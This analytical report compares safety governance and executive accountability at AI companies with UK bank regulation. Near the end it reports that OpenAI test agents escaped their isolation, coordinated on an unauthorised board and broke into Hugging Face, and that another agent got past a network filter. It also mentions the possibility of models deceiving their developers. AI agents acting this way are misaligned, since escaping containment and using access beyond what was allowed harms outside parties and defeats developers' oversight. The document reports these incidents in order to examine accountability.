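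### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The officer is a "designated member of staff" who approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, checks whether the company puts enough resources into the policy, receives reports of non-compliance and interprets unclear rules. Company experts draft a risk report on Anthropic's models. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether the report is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead, then tell the board.

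The two decide together, so the officer appears to have a veto, but the policy has no procedure for disagreements. It also has no rule on who appoints or removes the officer, or whom the officer reports to. The officer is an employee, so the chief executive or the board could presumably give the job to someone else.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not name the person who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the company announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the role from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer (*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). Both men understood the models well, but both had senior jobs in developing them. This is the same conflict of interest a bank would have if its head of lending approved the risks of its loans.

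### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

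Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause is that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Kaplan told Time magazine it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan, whose job was to apply the policy, was therefore also defending the removal of its strictest rule. This is consistent with Anthropic's process for amending the policy, in which the chief executive and the officer who applies it propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to protect its mission.

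The officer's formal powers changed little, but the officer has less to rely on when using them. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop a release could point to a missing safeguard that the policy required. Under the new one, the officer has to argue that the remaining risk outweighs the benefits, and a chief executive could disagree in good faith. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy depends on trust because the company can change it at any time.

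Other changes strengthened outside checks. Anthropic (2026) records that a revision in April allowed the trust to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The company also promises to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and to pay for an outside check each year on whether it followed its own procedures, though not on whether its decisions were right.

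The board and the trust must approve a risk report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone attack a power grid. If the report concludes that Anthropic's safeguards make this unlikely, the chief executive and the officer can approve it. If it concludes that the danger is real but a competitor's model poses it too, the board and the trust must decide. Company staff write the report and the officer interprets the policy, so the two executives strongly influence who decides. Employees who read the full report could object, and the policy protects them from retaliation. They can report concerns about the officer to a board member.

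### The trust and the board

Anthropic applied to list its shares on the stock market in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and that the trustees have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so.

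Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). Neither is a company executive, which gives the committee some independence from the people it oversees.

Outsiders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that shareholders who want to do so must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, 10% of all its shares would be worth $150 billion, although the stake needed could be smaller because some shares carry no votes. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but they are the most likely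 parties to a dispute.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness and its committees

At OpenAI, one person runs the safety process, an internal group gives advice, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical work on the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, according to Capacity's *Sam Altman creates OpenAI’s ‘head of preparedness’ role to tackle AI risks* (2026). The framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. OpenAI must reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before releasing it, and must have safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level during development.

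The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the threats that the framework covers and recommends safeguards. Under the 2025 version of the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The head of preparedness therefore has a lot of influence over the evidence but no published right to stop a release. At Anthropic, by contrast, the officer must approve.

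When OpenAI created its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the committee's leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later Altman was no longer a member, and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee, so it no longer depends entirely on the company's goodwill.

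The post of head of preparedness has been less stable. Aleksander Madry held it in May 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over that July. In spring 2025 Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had started as an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. In December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the job at a salary of about $550,000 (Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025)). In February 2026 Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

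For about ten months, OpenAI seems to have had nobody with the title. Its advisory group and other safety staff carried on, so the work did not necessarily stop. But under the 12-week rule, a British bank could not have gone that long without an approved chief risk officer. Its regulator would also have known about the vacancy from the start.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large developers rely more on groups. The 2025 framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, required internal councils to approve the response when a model approached a dangerous level of ability. Meta's framework referred decisions to senior leaders. xAI, Elon Musk's company, provided for "risk owners" who would each answer for a particular danger. This is closer to a bank's prescribed responsibilities than anything at Google DeepMind or Meta, although xAI's framework did not identify the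 owners.

In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind and Meta set conditions for halting both development and release of a model, while xAI set them only for release. Meta's framework commits the company to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. An outsider cannot tell which executive would have to give the order to stop.

Leadership changes make it harder to tell who is responsible for safety. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running Google's AI efforts in August 2026 and is now the laboratory's chair, according to The National. A bank that replaced its chief executive would have to file a new statement for the successor and update its responsibilities map. No published rule requires Google to explain who took over Hassabis's safety responsibilities.

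| Role | What it can decide | Who can remove the holder | Holder by the last public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves risk reports and releases jointly with the chief executive | Not set out in the policy; presumably the chief executive or the board | Jared Kaplan (October 2024) |
| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Runs the framework, with no published veto | Presumably the chief executive | Dylan Scandinaro (February 2026) |
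| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards to the company's leaders | OpenAI's leaders | A group of senior staff |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Can delay a release, with the full board | The board | Zico Kolter, chair (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Approve the response to dangerous abilities | Google's management | Framework names no individuals |
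| Meta: senior leaders | Decide whether to continue or release | Meta's management | Framework names no individuals |
| xAI: risk owners | Manage a particular danger | xAI's management | Framework names no individuals |

Anyone can look up a British senior manager in the FCA's public register. The AI companies have no equivalent, so in December 2026 the public has to judge whether a post is filled from announcements that may be two years old.

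### Comparison with a UK senior manager

Only the posts at Anthropic and OpenAI are specific enough to compare with a UK senior manager's.

| | UK senior manager | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's head of preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | A regulator approves the person before they start | None | None |
| Written statement | A personal statement of responsibilities, sent to the regulator | A public list of duties, without the holder's name | A job description, alongside the framework |
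| Legal duty | Conduct Rules and the duty of responsibility | None attached to the post | None attached to the post |
| Handover | The bank must take reasonable steps to inform the successor | No published requirement | No published requirement |
| Regulator access | Regulators can demand documents and interviews | None attached to the post; the board, the trust and some reviewers see reports | None attached to the post; a board committee receives briefings |
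| Personal sanction | Fine or ban from the industry | Whatever the company decides | Whatever the company decides |

Anthropic comes closest to matching the written statements of responsibilities used in banking. Its list of duties is public, while a bank's statements go only to the regulator. But the list describes a post without recording who held it on a particular day. Anthropic could quickly fix this by adding a name and start date and keeping old copies.

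The legal status of the document matters too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but Anthropic addresses legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports criticism of this from Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, who argues that the separate compliance framework is weaker and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. If he is right, the officer is responsible for a stricter document than the one the law enforces.

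The lack of a sanction matters most after something has gone wrong. In October 2026 an OpenAI executive testified in Sydney about a breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Testifying is a form of accountability, since it puts an explanation on the record and can embarrass the company. But Australia's Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) covers only banks, insurers and pension trustees. OpenAI therefore did not have to file a statement showing whether this executive was responsible for the systems involved, and the regulators, APRA and ASIC, could not disqualify the executive for failing to take reasonable steps. A company can also choose whom to send to a hearing, and may send its best speaker rather than the person who made the decisions.

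An Australian bank executive at the same hearing could face questions about an accountability statement written before the breach, and the regulators could then pursue the matter themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controlling the risks of advanced AI. Mondaq describes four layers of checks:

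1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the controls as well.
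4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It does not specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and keep a bad report private. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

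Banks have had similar layers of oversight for years, and they do not always work. Internal auditors at Commonwealth Bank and the chief risk officer at TSB gave warnings, but nobody with enough authority made sure the banks dealt with them.

The accord leaves the same gap because it gives every task to a company, team, auditor or committee. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can escape its test environment, and the company's engineers promise a fix. If the fix is late, the committee can ask why, but the accord does not require the company to have named an executive who must answer. A company could close the gap itself by naming one person responsible for each layer and another for overdue problems.

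King Charles III presented another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles, in December. It states that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reports that the principles' supporters did not intend them to shape regulation. Sharing responsibility is reasonable when a customer misuses a model, but without further detail it also lets each company blame the other.

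### The case for internal roles

Insiders can act quickly. An officer who sees a worrying test result can halt a release the same day, without first proving to a court that the law allows it. British regulators, by comparison, can take weeks to approve a bank executive.

The companies also have technical knowledge that regulators lack, as Mondaq notes, and few outsiders could judge whether a test had revealed everything a model can do. If a law required a specialist in every such post, the companies would probably hire from each other, as OpenAI did with Scandinaro.

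Rules for AI also go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. By contrast, some of the simplest changes to the SMCR have required an Act of Parliament.

Some evidence suggests companies hold back even when it costs them money. In his reply to Calvin, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed decisions such as delaying a model called Mythos, blocking many biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi, often a critic of Anthropic, accepted that these decisions were expensive, though he thought circumstances had forced some of them. These decisions show that the people in charge can choose caution, but not that the officer's role made them do so.

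### The case against relying on them

The same speed and flexibility let a company weaken a commitment when it becomes expensive. Anthropic kept its officer but dropped the rule that would have given the officer the strongest grounds for a pause. The company announced the change and gave its reasons. A bank's risk officer, however, cannot work with the chief executive and the board to rewrite the reasonable-steps standard.

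Commercial pressure is also rising. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that the real test will come when public benefit conflicts with profit. To prepare for that, Sharma suggests that a board settle who can order a pause and who can override it, and require a written record before any override. Sharma also suggests that the board ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, to learn whether the company can afford one, and decide in advance what happens to a manager who goes around the rules.

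These steps would help, but the board would still judge its own executives, as bank boards do when they cut bonuses. An AI company's board may find it even harder to be strict, because the executives it would have to punish may be founders whose votes help elect some of its directors.

Internal safety officers also have less protection than one might expect from their titles. A British chief risk officer who opposes a dangerous loan can warn the chief executive that it could end both their careers. Kaplan and Scandinaro can appeal to the policy, their colleagues or the board, and can resign in public. Kaplan is hard to push aside because he is a co-founder. A hired specialist is in a weaker position, and a legal duty would help by giving the specialist a personal reason to refuse and the chief executive a reason to listen.

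## Whether the law could hold AI company leaders personally accountable for safety

The people in charge of safety at AI companies answer to their employers and boards. No law in the EU, the UK, California or New York appears to give them, or their chief executives, a personal duty, like a senior banker's, to take reasonable steps to keep their area safe. Several laws require the companies to explain how they manage serious risks, and a technology executive can already go to prison under one British law in narrow circumstances.

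### What existing laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A company can show it complies by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

The code's Safety and Security chapter commits companies to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The chapter presumes a company has done this if it separates four jobs. A board committee oversees how the company manages the risk. Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research, manage the risk itself. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not run research or product development. An auditor checks that the risk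 management system works. Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer, which would not fit this model unless somebody else did the monitoring.

Companies send the Commission a safety framework that, like a bank's responsibilities map, describes how they have allocated these jobs. But the code assigns responsibilities to roles, and the people who fill them have no legal duty of their own.

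The same commitment covers risk culture. It lists signs of a healthy one, including leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, pay that discourages excessive risk, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns. The PRA's rules require banks to name someone responsible for their culture, but the code does not require this of AI companies.

New York came closest to requiring AI developers to name the people responsible for compliance. The original version of its RAISE Act, from December 2025, required large developers to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that dropped this requirement. The amendments also removed the annual independent audit, whistleblower protections, and a ban on releasing a model that created an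 unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe its "internal governance practices" and give the state three contacts for official inquiries. A contact could be a junior lawyer with no influence over safety.

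California's SB 53, from which New York copied much of its law, does not require a named executive either. But it does require large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns and report these concerns to their officers and directors at least quarterly. The reports create a dated record of what the leaders knew, which is the evidence a regulator needs in a reasonable-steps case. New York's law requires no such channel. Illinois has a similar law that adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

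The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers social media and search services, is the closest precedent for personal liability at a technology company. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a company to provide information and to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company then commits an offence, such as giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

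In 2023 a group of Conservative MPs wanted managers to face prison for breaching the Act's duties to protect children. Ministers agreed to a narrower offence, which applies when a company disobeys certain formal decisions by Ofcom. Executives therefore know what they must do before they risk prosecution, but the offence does not cover harm that occurred before Ofcom's decision.

| Law | Whom the company must identify | Personal penalty | Maximum penalty for the company |
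|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Executives and a board committee, by role | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | None | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Three contacts for inquiries | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
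| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | $1 million per violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | A senior manager, if Ofcom asks | Up to two years in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

### New proposals in the UK and the US

Lawmakers have proposed many new duties for AI companies, but few for the people who run them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identified ten gaps in British law, including inadequate liability and redress, and called for a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. A new regulator would be able to pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

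Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. The Parliamentary Commission found similar problems in banks, yet the committee's proposed duties fall on companies rather than on their executives. The committee also wants criminal offences for harmful misuse and for "activities that enable it". These offences might apply to a developer's executives, depending on how ministers draft them.

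A duty on companies would make a personal duty for executives easier to create, because the UK's duty of responsibility for senior bankers applies only when their firm has broken a rule. If Parliament required AI developers to prevent harm, a later law could make a named executive responsible for the company's compliance.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The government has mainly relied on cooperation. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed international guardrails and offered to have the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluate companies' models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the risks. Hassabis no longer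 ran Google's AI efforts, so he may not have been the person who decides what Google releases.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could be a quicker route to a personal duty. The government introduced it in November 2025 to cover data centres, IT service providers and other critical suppliers, with fines for organisations. In October, the Commons committee said it would assess the bill's protections against evidence from AI companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The EU's equivalent, the NIS2 directive, goes further than the bill as introduced: it requires directors of covered organisations to approve and oversee security measures, allows countries to hold them liable, and lets authorities seek a temporary ban on a chief executive. Parliament could copy these provisions, although a cybersecurity law would cover only part of what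 makes a model dangerous.

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their makers. The GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal a month later, would create criminal fines for offering chatbots that encourage children to engage in sexual conduct or kill themselves. Neither bill would require a company to name the executive responsible for the safety of its models.

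### Whether a duty needs a licence

A bank cannot operate without a regulator's authorisation, so the regulator can refuse an unsuitable executive and can ban one from every other authorised firm. Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. New York's disclosure statement comes closest to one, because a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in the state without filing it. But the Act gives the state no express power to reject a developer as unfit. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

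The Online Safety Act shows that a personal duty can work without licensing, because the companies it covers do not need licences. But a ban on an executive needs a defined industry, or the executive could move to an unregistered competitor. A public list of large developers, which New York must now maintain, would be enough to define the industry.

Location is a harder problem for the UK because most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put it. The UK could require each developer that sells there to name an executive, much as foreign banks must name someone to run their British branch. A developer might then name the head of its London sales office, who cannot stop a training run in California. The law would have to require that the named executive have authority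 over the model, and Parliament would need to be willing to restrict sales by a company that refused.

California and New York are better placed to hold AI company leaders accountable because the leading American developers have offices there. Their laws could reach the executives who make the decisions, unless Congress overrides those laws, as the White House has urged.

### Clear rules to break

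AI developers write most of the rules they must follow. Under New York's law, a company can face a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The company can change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A named executive who was personally liable for breaches would have a reason to make the framework vague.

The original New York law made companies state their commitments precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether they had kept them. It also banned releases that created an unreasonable risk. Restoring those two provisions would give a personal duty more substance than restoring the requirement to name senior personnel, because the person who held the duty would be responsible for a rule that the company could not rewrite.

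Alternatively, a law could follow the example of Ireland, which can discipline a banker for failing to take reasonable steps without first showing that the bank broke a rule. A regulator would still have to say what a competent person in the same job would have done, which would be hard because only a few people in the world run safety at a leading AI company and their practices change quickly.

UK finance has the same difficulty, even though its regulators have ten years' experience with the SMCR. Suppose Anna Marsh is responsible for lending at the fictional Calder Bank, where her division uses an AI agent to decide on loans. After the developer updates the model, the agent begins to reject applicants unfairly. Marsh cannot inspect the model. She could test the agent before launch, limit its authority, compare its decisions with those of staff, and keep a way to switch it off, but nobody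 has told her how much of this is enough.

In 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether they should create a prescribed responsibility for AI. Most respondents thought it would not help, partly because AI affects so many areas of a bank that one person could not sensibly answer for all of it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The same month, the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior executives, to review how more autonomous AI could change retail finance and whether regulation would need to adapt.

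A developer's executives have an easier task than Marsh in one respect, because they can examine the model, the training process and the test results. At present, her bank has a legal duty to manage its supplier, but the supplier's executives have no matching duty. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate important AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties", which would let financial regulators supervise their services to banks. Designation would place obligations on the supplier as a company, not on its executives personally, and would cover only what it provides to finance.

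The clearest rules for AI executives would cover controls that engineers already understand. A company can check whether a model can reach the internet from a closed environment, who can copy its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and how fast staff can shut it down. Whether a model will deceive its users, however, is a research question.

### Access to the evidence

The HBOS investigators had full legal powers but brought no case. British authorities have much less access to AI companies. Regulators cannot test models before release, and AISI has no statutory powers, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. A company can therefore decline a test or stop cooperating if an inquiry turns to its executives.

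New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will soon receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports. But the companies themselves write the reports and summaries that DIGIT will receive, and a case against an executive would need the emails and test logs behind them.

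DIGIT belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires each bank's chief executive and head of information security to sign an annual cybersecurity statement. They must either certify that the bank materially complied with the rules or admit where it did not. DIGIT can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to make developers name the executive responsible for each part of their framework and have that person sign a similar statement. This would probably not create a new personal penalty, which would need legislation, but it would produce the signed, dated evidence that regulators lacked at HBOS.

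### A penalty that matters to a founder

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion. Its founder has a salary of $500,000 and owns 2% of the shares, worth $20 billion. Its head of safety earns $550,000 and has few other assets.

| Penalty | Founder | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of 40% of salary | $200,000, or 0.001% of the founder's shares | $220,000, a serious loss |
| Cancelled bonus | Little effect, because the founder already owns the shares | A large part of the year's pay |
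| Industry ban | Loses the job but keeps the shares and their votes | Loses the career |
| Prison | Loses liberty | Loses liberty |

Bank-style penalties would therefore frighten the hired specialist much more than the founder, who is more likely to have made the decision. A law that names only the specialist could make things worse, because the founder could blame the specialist for a release the founder had insisted on. The law would also need to name the chief executive, as the British regime does for banks through the SMF1 role.

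Financial law also gives regulators power over a bank's owners. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a British bank needs approval, and regulators can object to an existing owner and restrict the votes attached to their shares. A similar power over AI companies would affect founders whose influence comes mainly from votes. Without it, a co-founder banned from management at Anthropic, where the co-founders have a majority of the votes on most matters, would still help choose some of the directors.

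Prison affects rich and poor executives in similar ways, but prosecutors have to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. That would be very hard if the offence depended on a judgement about how dangerous a model was. It is easier when the offence is a specific act, like lying to a regulator or destroying test results, and most UK penalties against senior managers have been for acts of this kind. The Online Safety Act's offence of failing to prevent false information would therefore be easier to apply to AI companies than a general crime of unsafe development. New York already bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it penalises the company rather than its executives.

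### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on hacking tasks when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* cites the break-in as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. METR, which investigated independently, reported that the test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

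The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Under a bank-style law, OpenAI would have filed statements of responsibilities before the test. Its published Preparedness Framework would have made the head of preparedness an obvious person to name, but that post does not necessarily control the computers on which tests run. At least four executives could have had a share:

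| Executive | Likely responsibility | What a regulator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Approving and running the test | Did they know what the agents could do if the isolation failed? |
| Head of security | The closed environment and its network | Had someone outside the research team tried to break the isolation? |
| Head of preparedness | Checking that tests follow the safety framework | Did the framework cover internal tests, and could they stop one? |
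| Chief executive | Resolving disagreements and providing resources | Had anyone asked for more time or staff, and what was the answer? |

Like payment screening at Calder Bank, isolation would be the hardest area to assign, because research staff use the environment and security staff protect it. Writing the statements would have forced OpenAI to decide who was responsible for isolation before the test began. It might still have chosen badly, for example by putting the environment under whoever was most eager to run the test.

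To decide whether an executive took reasonable steps, a regulator would look at what they knew in early July, including earlier warnings about the agents or the environment, and whether they matched their checks to the danger. An executive could meet this standard even if agents escaped. For a test that encourages 1,200 agents to hack, a competent executive would probably want proof that the agents could not reach the internet or one another, and continuous monitoring by someone with authority to stop the test.

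The week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's finding would matter as much as the escape. If alerts reached staff on 11 July and nobody acted, the person responsible for monitoring would have a weak defence. If the agents' activity triggered no alerts, the regulator would ask who decided which alerts to set up. The public record does not show whether there were alerts or how staff responded to them, so nobody can fairly say that any OpenAI executive would have failed the test.

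Executives would find a second incident harder to defend. According to OpenAI's account, reported by the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. Every named executive would have known from the earlier incident that isolation could fail, so the regulator would concentrate on what they had changed since. They could point to OpenAI's two-week pause of part of its training over the summer.

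The incident might not even be reportable under the new state laws. In the New York text, a "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody reported harm on that scale at Hugging Face. Investigators could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but the definition excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. A personal duty to report promptly would do little unless lawmakers also lowered this threshold to cover near misses.

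### Making the company pay instead

The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law already applies this rule to activities such as blasting, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that it should also apply to frontier AI development. Victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside the company. Developers also use contracts to shift liability to the smaller businesses that buy their models.

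English law currently puts victims in a weaker position. Mondaq's *AI Liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, expects contracts to decide most disputes about AI harm, with negligence as the main route where no contract applies. Pinsent Masons reports that a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its model, unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse it should have stopped. Lawfare argues that even ordinary negligence suits could push developers towards safer practices while no regulatory regime exists.

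Strict liability has a large practical advantage over a personal duty because nobody has to define reasonable steps. The company, which knows more about its models than any court, decides which precautions are worth the money. Strict liability also costs founders money through their shares. If a $1 trillion company had to pay $50 billion in damages, a founder who owned 2% would lose about $1 billion, far more than any fine based on salary.

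Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose the same company could add $8 billion to its value by releasing a model three months early, with a 0.5% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The average harm is $10 billion, so society would lose $2 billion on average. But the company could pay at most $1 trillion, so its average cost would be only $5 billion, and it would go ahead. The founder would gain $160 million from the early release and lose an average of $100 million from the company's liability.

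A ban imposed only after a catastrophe would hardly change this. At a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the founder would have to value the job at more than $12 billion for the ban to change the decision. If the early release also had a 10% chance of a serious near miss, and regulators always banned the person responsible for one, that threshold would fall to $600 million. A personal duty could therefore matter most for failures like the one at Hugging Face, which cause too little damage for a large lawsuit but show that a safeguard does not work. The figures are invented, and judging by the UK's enforcement record, regulators would ban far fewer people than the example assumes.

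Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the same problem. Many countries make nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents and require them to hold insurance or other financial security up to a limit. An insurer would want to inspect an AI company's safeguards before covering it, giving an outsider access without a new regulator. But insurers would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened, and the state would probably still bear the largest losses.

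Strict liability would also discourage defensive record-keeping, because records would not reduce what the company owes after an accident. The company might even name its own responsible executives to ensure that someone tested its safeguards properly, but outsiders could not check whom it had named or discipline that person for a near miss.
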